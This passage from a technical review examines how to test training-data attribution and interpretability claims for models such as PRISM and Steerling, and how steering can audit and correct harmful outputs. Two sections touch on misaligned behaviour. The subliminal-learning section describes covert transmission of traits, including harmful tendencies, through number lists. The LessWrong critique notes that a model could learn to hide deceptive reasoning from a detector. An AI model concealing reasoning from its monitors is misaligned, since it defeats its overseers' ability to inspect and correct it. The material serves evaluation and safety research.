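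The sets overlap, so each sink serves about 75,000 articles, still far fewer than the 6 million served by each shared neuron. This difference separates facts found in one article from facts repeated across many, without labels for individual facts. When a fact appears in only one article, updates from other articles keep disturbing the shared neurons, so the sinks learn it first. The error then falls, leaving little training signal for the shared neurons to learn the fact. Facts repeated across many articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

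The program switches off an article by using the sinks of the most similar other article instead. Ghosal and colleagues then measured the truth ratio, the probability of the correct answer to a question divided by the average probability of plausible wrong ones. Ratios for facts found in several articles barely changed. Ratios for most facts found in only one article fell towards zero, and the exceptions were largely facts that a model retrained without the article could also infer. Average ratios closely matched those of the retrained model for all these groups. This is strong evidence about groups of facts, but it doesn't show that the two models agree on each fact.

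A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's sinks turned off, the model matched one that had never trained on the books, both in its loss on the text and in how quickly it learned the content in further training. Separating the sources did not noticeably harm the model's general ability. Its average benchmark score was 0.560, compared with 0.555 for a standard transformer.

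Ghosal and colleagues propose attributing outputs to a source by comparing them with the source switched on and off, but leave testing this to future work. This would be attribution by construction at the level of a document, and the retraining results make it promising. As with retraining, though, switching off one of two articles that state the same fact may not change the output, which leaves the user without a source. Checking every article would also take millions of runs per answer, so users would need a shortlist. In normal use, the model activates one article's sinks based on a comparison of embeddings, so the active article's name shows only which source was most similar to the prompt.

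### Choosing the unit before training

| Method | Smallest unit tested | What the sources share | Match with never training on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite Pretrain | Document | All parameters | No part to switch off |
| FlexOlmo | Owner's collection | A frozen public model | Exact without router tuning |
| Selective gradient masking | Subject | Everything outside the reserved part | Can remove more than the labelled text taught |
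| Natively unlearnable model | Article | Attention and 500 neurons per layer | Close on average |

Developers can add new titles to a source-naming model by training it further, but the other methods require them to decide in advance what someone may later want to switch off. Small units can't always be combined into larger ones. Suppose two articles in a newspaper named the same witness, and no other source did. Because both articles reinforce the name, the shared neurons of a natively unlearnable model might learn it. Switching off both articles would then leave the name in the model, while retraining without them would remove it. Treating the whole newspaper as one source would probably solve this, but then nobody could switch off a single article. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match the original units as an open problem.

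Later training can also undo the separation. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that freezing the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, works poorly when owners teach a model skills after pretraining. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 on its own task when the shared layers were frozen and 46.4 when they were trained too. The paper's method therefore lets each owner train a copy of the shared layers and averages the copies at the end. If an owner later withdraws, deleting their expert leaves their contribution to that average in the model.

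## Testing whether the attribution is faithful

Ghosal and colleagues used the most direct test. They switched off an article in their model and compared the result with a model retrained without that article. Retraining takes a lot of computation, though, and tests that need much less can reveal many failures. It makes sense to start with checks that need only the finished model, then add control models and human judges, and retrain last.

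### Five conditions for an attribution

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of attribution, if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The named parts belong to the calculation that produces the output | A separate classifier can detect "sport" in the hidden state, but the model doesn't use that information |
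| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it | A concept has a score of 1.8, but switching it off lowers the logit by 0.2 |
| Validity | The change produces a state that the model met in training | A tester replaces a word with zeros, which never occurred in training |
| Interpretation | The description matches what the part encodes | A concept labelled "sports" also encodes gender |
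| Coverage | The named parts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | The residual decides which word the model writes |

The first three conditions concern cause and effect inside the model, and the last two concern what a person can learn from the explanation. Agreement allows the predicted and observed changes in a logit to differ by at most a tolerance ξ, and coverage has a minimum share, ζ. The definition doesn't set either number. A developer should choose both before testing, because almost any result can pass if the thresholds are chosen afterwards.

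Steerling's training constantly replaced words with a mask, so masking a word in the prompt is a valid way to test what would happen without it. However, the method that scores the prompt's words gradually moves each word's vector from the mask's vector to the word's own and adds up the gradients along the way. Only the two ends of this path occurred in training, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made up of states the model was trained on.

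None of the five conditions concerns how a model learned. Steerling's concepts could meet all of them without giving a user any information about which documents shaped a prediction. Madsen and colleagues don't hold their training-data search to a causal standard, and they give scores for input words and for concepts as examples of attributions that can meet the conditions. The conditions are therefore a good basis for testing a model's internal parts, but a claim about training data needs further tests.

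### An exact sum is not enough

The quickest check is to look at the residual. PRISM's logits always equal Wz, whatever its prototypes are, because the residual is defined as everything the prototypes don't account for. In the earlier example with z = (3, 1), replacing the learned prototype with an arbitrary one would leave the logits unchanged.

| | Learned prototype (3, 0) | Arbitrary prototype (0, 2) |
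|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with z | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| Prototype's contribution | (2.846, 0) | (0, 0.632) |
| Residual | (0.154, 1) | (3, 0.368) |
| Total | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Residual's squared length, as a share of z's | 10% | 91% |

Both sums are exact, but the second prototype contributes nothing to "nest", the model's top prediction. Deleting every prototype from a finished PRISM model would not change its predictions.

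Steerling's concept module could also be removed after training without changing the model's predictions, which weakens the claim of nativeness. The module splits the hidden state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. During training, residual dropout and teacher forcing can make the sum of these parts differ from the original hidden state. Neither operates when the model is in use, so the parts add up to the hidden state that entered the module. Madsen and colleagues warn that if the residual does most of the predicting, the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

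Splitting the hidden state into named parts and a residual is more meaningful when the residual is small, because the named parts then account for most of the hidden state. It also means more when training shapes the backbone, as PRISM's extra losses and Steerling's concept loss do.

Even a small residual can change the prediction when two words have similar logits. If the prototypes give "nest" a logit of 2.0 and "house" 1.9, a residual that adds 0.3 to "house" reverses their order. A useful pass criterion would therefore consider both the residual's size and its effect on the prediction. For example, a developer could require the most likely word to stay the same in nine out of ten cases when the residual is removed. An explanation whose prototypes have large scores would still fail if the residual usually determined which word ranked first.

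### Removing a part and comparing the effect

If a part's score is meant to show how much it contributes to the output, removing the part should change the output by that amount. A tester writes down the predicted change, switches the part off and compares the actual change with the prediction.

The result of switching off a concept depends on whether the residual is held constant or recalculated. In the earlier Steerling example, the concept "bird behaviour" contributes 1.8 of the 3 points in the logit of "nest". If a tester switches the concept off and keeps the residual at (0.6, 0.4), the logit falls to 1.2, as predicted. If the program recalculates the residual, the residual grows to (2.4, 0.4) and the logit stays at 3. Ley and colleagues hold the residual constant when they remove or amplify a PRISM prototype.

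When the residual is held constant, the arithmetic guarantees agreement for a single token's logits, so Madsen and colleagues give this kind of model a tolerance of zero. Passing the test is a useful check on the software but provides no new evidence about the model.

The test is informative when it measures something the arithmetic doesn't guarantee, such as the effect on a whole passage. Steerling's score for a concept in a passage is the sum of its contributions to the logits of the words written. A concept can score high by raising the logit of every word in the vocabulary equally, which has no effect on the choice of words. To check for this, a tester could keep the passage fixed, switch the concept off at every position and measure how much less probable the passage becomes. The text must stay fixed because the first changed word would otherwise alter the context for all the later ones.

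The tester would then rank the concepts by score and by measured effect. The attribution would pass if the two rankings agreed closely, and much more than they would with randomly shuffled scores. If many of the highest-scoring concepts could be removed with little effect, the scores would be misleading even though each sum was correct.

Another real test is to change the hidden state earlier in the network. To steer Steerling towards a topic, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at a series of layers, and the later layers process the result. The company uses only the output head to calculate how strongly to add the direction, so that its largest effect on any logit equals a chosen target. Comparing that target with the logit shift observed after all the layers have run would show whether the direction has the same effect when added inside the backbone as it does at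 the output.

Removing a large part of the hidden state can also make a test less valid, because the output head may receive a hidden state unlike any in training. This probably caused some of the damage that Ley and colleagues measured after removing all of PRISM's prototypes. Removing Steerling's residual is a fairer test, because residual dropout trained the output head on hidden states with part of the residual missing.

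### Comparing with random and unclustered dictionaries

Prototypes can pass these tests without representing any recognisable group of training examples. The obvious control is a sparse dictionary trained to rebuild the hidden state without the clustering losses. Ley and colleagues trained one, and it left almost the same share to the residual as PRISM did (0.142 compared with 0.147), so a small residual doesn't distinguish them. A prototype model should therefore have to beat an unclustered dictionary on closeness to real contexts and on specificity, as PRISM does.

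A second control uses random directions. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random versions of sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones on tests of detecting known properties from a few features and of changing a model's output by editing features. Good scores on such tests may therefore be weak evidence of what training added.

Ley and colleagues report no comparison with random prototypes, but a rough baseline is easy to calculate. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of PRISM's hidden states on TinyStories, averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036. The closest of 1,024 random prototypes to a given context would therefore have a similarity of about 0.12, and the closest of a million random contexts to a given prototype about 0.18.

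PRISM scored 0.869 and 0.987 on these two measures, far above chance. The unclustered dictionary scored 0.179 on the second, about what random directions would give. The comparison with random directions is only approximate, because real hidden states aren't spread evenly in all directions, but it supports the view that the prototypes' link to real contexts comes from the clustering losses.

A stricter control would fix the prototypes at their random starting values and train the rest of the model with the clustering losses. The backbone might learn to arrange its hidden states around these arbitrary points. The resulting groups could still be sensible, but high closeness scores would then be weak evidence that the groups are sensible, because any set of points could get high scores after enough training.

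Rankings of training text also need controls, and two good ones are BM25 and a search with an embedding model unrelated to the model being explained. If either finds influential examples as well as a ranking that uses the model's internal parts, those parts don't improve the ranking. The second control would be hard for Steerling's search to outperform, because that search is trained to imitate an embedding model.

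### Asking whether people see the same likeness

For a prototype explanation to hold, Hoffmann and colleagues require that the model treat two image patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. Their experiments on bird photographs tested each direction of this requirement separately.

In the noise experiment, the network matched a bird's head to a bird's stomach, which shows that it can treat parts as similar when they look different to people. In the compression experiment, the similarity scores dropped for photographs that looked almost unchanged, so images that look alike can also get different scores. Accuracy dropped on those photographs too, which supports the conclusion that the network had relied on compression artefacts.

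Developers usually examine prototypes by looking at their closest matches. Chen and colleagues did this for ProtoPNet and found that the closest patches generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. This is evidence for the first direction on ordinary photographs, but it can't test the second, because a list of matches leaves out everything the network failed to match.

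Later work on image models raised similar doubts. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that prototype explanations can be fragile, citing an evaluation of prototype networks by Qihan Huang and colleagues and a human-centred analysis by Omid Davoodi and colleagues, both from 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that people easily notice a mistake about a bird but may miss one in a medical scan. Language models probably fall between these two cases, since anyone can read the matched sentences but may not notice which of their many shared features the model used.

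A prototype's nearest training contexts can leave it unclear what the prototype responds to. Claude labelled one PRISM prototype "psychological concepts", and it favours words such as "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". Two of its nearest training contexts are about education, and both end with the words "a sense of". The prototype might respond to the phrase, the subject or both. To find out, a tester could check whether it responds to "The detective had a sense of", which isn't about education, and to a sentence about schools that doesn't contain the phrase.

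The first direction is easy to test with readers. Each reader sees a context and four training passages, one of which shares the context's main prototype, and picks the closest match. The model passes if readers do much better than the 25% expected from guessing. For the second direction, the tester makes changes a reader would consider trivial, such as swapping quotation marks or adding line breaks, and checks whether the same prototypes stay active. Formatting is a likely counterpart to compression artefacts, because websites have their own layouts and stock phrases, and some PRISM prototypes respond specifically to web addresses and phrases like "For more information, please".

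Ley and colleagues publish a gallery of prototypes, but they chose examples whose favoured words clearly matched their training contexts. The gallery shows that readable prototypes exist, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. A fair test would draw prototypes at random, perhaps giving more weight to those that are active most often.

To test its concept names, Guide Labs gave nine annotators lists of words characteristic of 100 concepts and asked them to name the concepts without seeing the existing names. They judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable concept, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. Eight annotators then rated names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from.

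| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the taxonomy | 2.08 |

This test of the names is well designed because the annotators had to reject plausible wrong answers. It also shows that a fair number of concepts are unclear before any model uses them. The study covered only the concept library, though, so it remains to be tested whether Steerling activates a concept in the passages where a reader would expect it.

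### Retraining without the named examples

The tests so far examine the finished model, but finding out whether an example mattered in training requires changing the training data. The basic procedure is to choose some outputs, remove the highest-ranked training examples for each, retrain the model and measure how much less probable each output becomes. Removing the same number of random examples provides a baseline, and removing the examples that BM25 ranks highest provides one that is harder to beat.

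A good attribution should clearly beat both baselines, on average over several outputs and training runs. Removing a group of examples is more informative than removing one, because another document often states the same fact. If removing the top-ranked examples has no more effect than removing random ones, they may still resemble the output, but a developer shouldn't rely on deleting them to change it.

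No one appears to have published this test for PRISM or Steerling. Ley and colleagues call retraining studies an important next step. They argue that their scores serve a different purpose, which is to show which parts of the finished model a training example and an output share, and that retraining is not the only standard for explaining one particular model. This is a reasonable defence of the scores as descriptions of the model. But they also present PRISM as a way to find which training examples drive an output, and they criticise older methods for giving estimates that can fail to match retraining, so PRISM should be held to the same standard.

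The test would be affordable with a small model. Ley and colleagues trained their 124-million-parameter model of web text on a single graphics processor, and their attribution experiments used a TinyStories model of the same size. Most outsiders could not retrain Steerling from scratch, but Guide Labs trained many smaller models with the same concept module and could use one of them for the test.

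A test can also repeat only the last stage of training. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studies a harmful behaviour that appeared in the OLMo 2 models during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. For each attribution method, the researchers removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, repeated that stage from the checkpoint before it, and compared the results with a model trained on the unchanged data. Swapping is useful because it reverses what the examples teach instead of just leaving it out. The behaviour also arose naturally, whereas many tests use deliberately poisoned data. Goodfire tested post-hoc methods, but the same procedure would work for a prototype model.

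When repeating even one stage of training would take too much compute, a developer can train the finished model a little further with some examples included or left out. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution*, Wei and colleagues propose this test as the standard for judging methods that have access only to the final model. Their version accounts for randomness in the further training, and for how a model whose training stopped early would keep changing if trained further on the same data. This test suits Ley and colleagues' question about a particular model better than retraining does, but it can't show how an example influenced the early development of the backbone.

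A retraining test may fail because the attribution missed the important examples, or because the behaviour does not depend on any small group of examples. If nearly every answer in the training data is polite, deleting the most polite tenth will probably leave the model polite. A developer can distinguish the two cases by also testing a behaviour known to come from a small set of examples. If the method finds that set and removing it ends the behaviour, a failure on another behaviour more likely means that it depends on many examples.

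### Planting examples with a known effect

Testers can plant examples in the training data so that they know the source of a fact. A tester might invent a bird, the glass wren, and add 50 documents that say it builds its nest from bottle glass. Another 50 could mention the bird without describing its nest, and 50 more could describe other birds that build nests from glass. After training, the model should be able to answer questions about the glass wren's nest, and the attribution should rank the first 50 documents above the other 100. If the three groups are mixed together in the ranking, the attribution reflects the subject but doesn't identify the source of the fact.

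Developers of source-naming models already run such tests with invented documents. In the earlier Cite Pretrain experiments, the model trained with the best method cited the right invented document only 24.4% of the time. PRISM and Steerling have no comparable published result.

Planted facts are a fairly easy test, because the documents contain the words a search would look for. A harder test uses text whose words don't reveal its effect on the model. *Subliminal Learning* describes an experiment in which a language model, prompted to love owls, wrote long lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers trained a second model on these lists, and its preference for owls rose substantially. The same thing happened with other animals and with trees. Harmful tendencies also spread this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

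The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (Nature Asia, 2026) explains that developers often train one model on another's output, and that an unwanted trait can persist even after they scrub it from the training data. An attribution method that could find the responsible examples would be valuable, but one that reported only similar text would give false reassurance.

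A developer could turn the experiment into a test by training a model on 5,000 lists from the owl-loving model and 5,000 from the same model without the prompt. The two groups would look alike, so a ranking based on appearance would put about 500 of the owl lists in its top 1,000, and rarely more than about 530 by chance. A method that consistently found many more owl lists would be detecting something that a reader can't see.

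Exact matching and BM25 would have almost nothing to match, since the question "What is your favourite animal?" shares no words with a list of numbers. Steerling's search would probably return passages about animals. The question and the lists would probably activate different prototypes, which would keep PRISM's score close to zero. The score also holds the backbone fixed, and much of the lists' effect would probably come from changes to the backbone. Influence functions that cover all the parameters have a better chance of finding the lists in principle, but each list's effect may be too small for them to detect.

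Lists of numbers are unusual enough that a cautious developer might delete them. A more realistic version would hide the trait in ordinary answers to ordinary questions, mix these with similar answers from a neutral model, and record which answers carry the trait. This would test whether the attribution still works when neither the topic nor the format reveals the source.

### Repeating the training with different seeds

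A seed is a number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. A developer could train three models with different seeds and measure how much each of two documents supports the same output in each model.

| Document | First model | Second model | Third model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

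A developer with only the first model would conclude that B mattered three times as much as A. The average would be a better guide for deciding whether to keep B in the next model's training data.

An attribution may be correct even if it changes with the seed, because B may really have had a large effect on the first model. A tester would check this by comparing the attributions with measured effects for each model separately. If both vary together, the attributions are faithful to each model but are of little use for drawing general conclusions about the data. If the attributions vary while the effects stay the same, the variation is an error.

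Two models with the same accuracy can have contradictory explanations, and sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds find different features. Madsen and colleagues argue that deciding on the explanation's format before training reduces this problem. Steerling's known concepts have the same labels in every training run, so a developer can compare "bird behaviour" across models, although the models may not rely on it equally. The 101,196 unknown concepts have no fixed meaning from one run to the next.

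PRISM's prototypes start from random values, so prototype 605 in one model has no particular relation to prototype 605 in another. To compare the models, a tester would have to match prototypes by the training contexts near them, or compare the final rankings of training documents instead. Ley and colleagues criticise older methods for confusing the effect of an example with the randomness of training, but they report only one result for each PRISM setting in their TinyStories comparisons.

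### Whether training on labels only makes a model look interpretable

A post on the forum LessWrong criticizes Guide Labs for training its model Steerling to produce its own explanation. It compares the loss that matches activations to concept labels with "The Most Forbidden Technique", a name for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Such training might make the model look interpretable while its decisions depend on something else.

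Steerling's training answers part of the objection. The warning about the technique is most serious when training penalises a model for what an inspection reveals, since the model may then learn to hide it. For example, a model penalised whenever a detector found deceptive reasoning could become either less deceptive or harder to detect. Steerling's concept loss rewards the model for correctly recognising a label and doesn't penalise it for writing about the topic, so it is unlikely to teach the model to hide anything.

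Teacher forcing also trained the output head to predict words from the correct labels, so the concepts can affect the output. A loss that only trained the activations to match the labels would not do this. One of the company's measurements supports this reply. Madsen and colleagues use four measures of interpretability. Three closely follow the training losses, so good scores on those partly reflect what the model was trained to do. The fourth measures whether a concept's direction favours words that fit its name, which no loss rewards directly. That score improved when teacher forcing continued through pretraining, as one would expect if the output head had learned to use the labels.

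The objection still applies because the labelled concepts don't have to contain all the model's information about a topic. Steerling could activate "bird behaviour" correctly and also represent birds in its unknown concepts or its residual. Removing the labelled concept would then change the passage less than the concept's name suggests. The 85% average concept contribution can't show whether this happens, because it counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together.

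As a control, Guide Labs could train a small model on the same text with the labels shuffled, so that each passage gets the labels of another passage chosen at random. The sum would still be exact, and the unknown concepts could still keep the residual small. If the total concept contribution stayed at about 85%, that figure would not be evidence that the labels matter. Guide Labs could then remove individual concepts from both models and compare the effects. If the effects were much larger and more specific with the correct labels, that would be strong evidence against the objection.

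The objection also applies to PRISM, because its clustering losses reward the same closeness that Ley and colleagues use as evidence of grounding. They measured this closeness on text outside the training set, so it generalises. But only tests of something the losses didn't reward can show whether it reflects a similarity people recognise or an influence on training.

### Results by design

In the table, "not run" means no published result is known, and a dash means the test doesn't apply to that design. The nearest-neighbour classifiers are those of Su and colleagues, and the source-naming models are those trained with Active Indexing.

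| Design | Small residual | Removing a part | Random or unclustered control | Human judgement | Retraining | Planted examples | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour classifiers | Passed, no residual | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| PRISM | Passed on TinyStories | Passed for logits, by arithmetic | Passed against unclustered; random not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
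| Steerling's concepts | Passed, counting unlabelled concepts | Passed for logits, by arithmetic | Not run | Passed for names only | — | — | Not run |
| Steerling's training-data search | — | Failed, not part of the prediction | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Source-naming models | — | Failed, no part to remove | — | — | Not run | Failed on most citations | Not run |
| FlexOlmo | — | — | — | — | Passed by design, without router tuning | Not run | Not run |
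| Natively unlearnable model | — | — | — | — | Passed on average | Not run | Not run |

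## Auditing an output and correcting the model

Researchers have not published most of these tests for PRISM or Steerling, so a developer investigating a bad answer with either model should treat the model's attribution as a lead to check. A full audit has six steps: find the components that made the output more likely, read their labels, fetch related training passages, form a hypothesis, intervene, and check for side effects.

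In March 2026, Guide Labs published an audit of harmful outputs from Steerling-8B. In one example, the model wrote about a homemade smoke device, and a search of the training text found a similar guide. The company then demonstrated a correction, but on other prompts.

### Finding the components that raised the output

The auditor first has to decide which words need explaining. Many words in a dangerous guide are harmless, and the important ones may be at the start, where the model begins to answer instead of refusing. Steerling scores each concept over the whole passage, so a concept that supports harmless words throughout can outrank one that affected only whether the model answered.

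It also helps to compare the chosen word with the alternative. Suppose the guide begins with "You", while a refusal would begin with "I".

| Component | Added to "You" | Added to "I" | Advantage to "You" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chemical recipes" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| An unlabelled concept | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

"Chemical recipes" adds more to the score for "You" than the unlabelled concept does, but removing "chemical recipes" would still leave "You" ahead of "I", 2.2 to 1.8. Removing the unlabelled concept would put "I" ahead, 2.7 to 2.4. An auditor who looked only at the highest-scoring label would therefore suppress the wrong component.

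The auditor may conclude from sums like these that a component favoured the guide over a refusal in this context. The sums don't explain why the component was active, because the backbone calculates the activations from the prompt. The auditor can look for a cause in the prompt by rewording the request and checking whether the same components stay active.

### Whether the labels can be trusted

A label such as "chemical recipes" is useful only if it describes what the component responds to. For Steerling, the best evidence is the Atlas study, in which raters judged that a word list formed a clear concept 55% of the time. The machine-written names also scored higher than the human-written ones (3.98 versus 3.50). Madsen and colleagues chose the words by their lift, which measures how much more common a word is in text about a concept than in text generally. If a word occurs in 2% of the passages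 with a concept and 0.1% of all passages, its lift is 20.

Agreement about the word lists was only moderate. The machine-written names scored 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of ratings, compared with 63% for the human-written ones.

The comparison slightly favored the language model, which had seen 50 to 100 tags for each cluster before naming the concepts, while the people had only the word list. Still, the model's advantage was smaller for incoherent lists (0.22 points) than for clearer ones (more than 0.5). Madsen and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the model was naming real patterns, since names that merely sounded plausible should have done equally well on both.

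The study supports the names as descriptions of the word lists, but an auditor also needs to know whether Steerling's internal concepts match their names. The company scored concepts on whether their directions favour words that fit their names, and the average after mid-training was 3.77 out of 5. Unlike pretraining, mid-training included a short steering phase that trained concepts to favour their high-lift words, so the score partly reflects that training.

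Claude wrote PRISM's labels, and no such human study has checked them. Ley and colleagues describe them as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour. With either model, the auditor can use a label to decide what to test next, but should read the component's favoured words and a range of its training contexts before suppressing the component.

### Fetching the training passages

The guide retrieved for the smoke-device answer looks like a convincing source. Guide Labs also published searches for harmless outputs, and these show that a result can be only loosely connected to the output. For a generated sentence identifying Barack Obama as the 44th US president, the results include a page about Abraham Lincoln. That page could have helped the model learn how people write about presidents, but a statement that Lincoln was the 16th president can't have taught it that Obama was the 44th.

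Other retrieved training examples resemble the output only in a general way. A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational is traced to an explanation of disproof by counterexample, a different method. A story about a mathematician in "Mathville" is traced to a description of a book about a girl who investigates mysteries at school. Guide Labs presents this match as evidence that the model's creative style has traceable origins, but the model could have learned the same style from thousands of other children's stories.

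The auditor can conclude only that the training data contains similar text, but that can still be useful in a safety audit. If the search finds weapons guides that a filter should have removed, the developer knows the filter failed, whether or not those guides caused the answer. The auditor can then check for copying by looking for exact matches.

In a PRISM audit, the prototypes' saved contexts and influence scores would be more closely connected to the model's calculation but would still leave out effects on the backbone.

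### Forming a hypothesis that could fail

The auditor now has a component, a label and some passages, which fit several explanations. They suggest a simple explanation, which is that the model was trained on a dangerous guide, learned a concept from it and reproduced what it had learned. The auditor needs to work out what this explanation and the others each predict.

| Possible cause | What the auditor would expect to find |
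|---|---|
| The model memorised one guide | Long exact matches, and little ability to write the guide in other words |
| It combined chemistry with the usual form of a how-to guide | Few exact matches, and equally fluent guides to devices that no training passage describes |
| It never learned to refuse | Direct answers to most requests, harmful or harmless |

The last explanation is especially relevant because Guide Labs audited a base model, one that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Such a model mostly continues text plausibly. If it answers dangerous questions because its training included too few refusals, the cause is missing data, which a search for similar passages can't retrieve. The search would still return smoke-device guides, since it always returns the closest text it has.

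### How Steerling adds and suppresses concepts

The next step is to change a component and see whether the answer changes. To steer towards a concept, Steerling first divides the concept's learned direction K by its length, giving a direction e of length 1. It then adds this direction, multiplied by a strength γ, to the hidden state at every masked position:

e = K / ‖K‖  and  h ← h + γe

The program repeats the addition at every layer from a chosen one onwards. The same strength would affect some concepts much more than others, because their directions line up differently with the output head. Madsen and colleagues therefore calculate a separate strength for each concept:

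γ = τ / max(e · W_y)

The maximum is over all words y in the vocabulary, and τ is the developer's target for the largest effect on any logit. Suppose a concept about publishing has K = (3, 4), so e = (0.6, 0.8). If the output head's row for "journal" is (1, 3), adding e raises that word's logit by 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. If this is the largest effect on any word, a target of τ = 6 gives a strength of 6/3 = 2.

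This calculation describes a single addition just before the output head. Adding the direction at ten layers would move the hidden state ten times as far, not counting how the later layers respond. The target makes concepts easier to compare, but it doesn't predict the actual change in the logits.

To suppress a concept, Steerling uses a negative strength and also subtracts the concept's effect from the logits. Plain subtraction has an awkward result, because a direction that raises some words lowers others, and subtracting a negative number raises them. When the company tried this with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The solution is a ReLU gate, which changes negative effects to zero before the subtraction:

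new logit = old logit − s · ReLU(e · W_y)

The table continues the example with a suppression strength s of 2.

| Word | Effect of the direction | Change with plain subtraction | Change with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| journal | 3.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| paper | 1.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| problem | −1.2 | +2.4 | 0 |

The gate applies only to the subtraction from the logits. Steerling also pushes the hidden state away from the concept, and that push still directly raises the logits of words such as "problem". The formula subtracts the same amount whether or not the concept is active, so it works rather like a fixed penalty on a list of words. Suppressing a publishing concept might make the model avoid "journal" even when writing about someone's diary.

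### How well steering works

Most of the measurements concern adding concepts. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored how strongly each concept appeared and how good the text was. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

Madsen and colleagues later compared steering with describing the concept in the prompt, scoring both on scales from 0 to 2. They tested 72 concepts on the model as it stood after pretraining.

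| Method | Concept score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but produced worse text. Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, because the model had not been trained with concept directions added. The steering phase added these directions during training and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing its high-lift words. Concept expression and text quality both improved, though text quality remained well below that of prompting.

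Nguyen gives a single example of suppression. A prompt describes a landlord who won't return a deposit and asks what the tenant can do. The unsteered model suggests legal action, a lawyer or mediation. The aim was to stop the model from mentioning landlord-tenant law by removing that concept's contribution. Successful suppression would probably make the answer worse for the tenant, so the auditor has to check both whether the concept has disappeared and whether the corrected model still helps the user.

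### Making the model refuse

Guide Labs used two methods to correct harmful answers. In the first, it suppressed the concepts that were active during the harmful output. In the second, it recorded the pattern of concept activations for "I cannot help with that" and imposed it on the model when the model received a dangerous request. In the published example, the base model listed household materials for an explosive device, and the steered model refused.

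On prompts from WildGuard, a dataset of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. The company reports that fine-tuning a Llama model of similar size on 10,000 corrective examples gave a worse result. The comparison changes both the model and the method, so it can't show which method would work better on Steerling.

Imposing the refusal pattern is also a poor test of the audit, because it could produce a refusal whether the harmful answer came from a memorised guide, general chemistry or a lack of refusals in training. It could also produce one if the request were harmless. The auditor can conclude from a refusal that the pattern can control the output, but not that the concepts named in the audit caused the original answer. To test whether they did, the auditor would need to suppress only those concepts and compare the result with suppressing others of similar strength.

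The company does not report how often the corrected model refused harmless requests. Measuring this is essential because a model that refused everything would also give no harmful answers. A good test set would include harmless questions close to the dangerous ones, such as how to store fireworks safely or what to do after inhaling smoke.

### Correcting answers with PRISM controllers

Ley and colleagues tried a more precise kind of correction for answers that are wrong rather than harmful. They kept a 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM model fixed and trained a small controller for each multiple-choice test. The controller raises or lowers the model's score for each answer option by an amount that depends on which prototypes were active.

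One question was about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb that gives similar light. The original model's answer was "white light", and the corrected model's was "heat". The controller reduced the effect of a prototype that favours words like "color", "tint" and "bright", and increased the effect of two that favour words like "electricity", "energy" and "heat".

A small correction can change the model's answer. In an invented example, suppose the original scores are −2.0 for "white light" and −2.3 for "heat". A colour prototype with an activation of 0.5 and a learned weight of −0.4 changes the first score by −0.2. An electricity prototype with an activation of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5 changes the second by +0.3. The new scores are −2.2 and −2.0, so the answer changes from "white light" to "heat".

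Ley and colleagues then retrieved training passages in which the electricity and heat prototypes were active. One explains that incandescent bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat. This passage supports the new answer, but the controller never used it. If the passage was in the model's training data, as the paper describes, the model had already trained on it when it chose "white light". The correction came more directly from the test's training questions, from which the controller learned its weights.

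Another example shows why it is important to decide what counts as a fault. When asked what the green parts of a living thing absorb, the model first chose "carbon dioxide" and then, with the controller, "light". Leaves absorb both, so the controller replaced one true answer with another that was scored as correct on the test.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. For comparison, Ley and colleagues trained the same kind of controller on features from a sparse autoencoder, which they fitted to the finished PRISM model.

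| Test | PRISM | With prototype controller | With autoencoder controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86 | 43.24 | 43.37 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20 | 37.20 | 34.20 |
| ARC Challenge | 30.38 | 31.50 | 29.44 |
| ARC Easy | 54.88 | 61.27 | 56.58 |
| Average | 40.58 | 43.30 | 40.90 |

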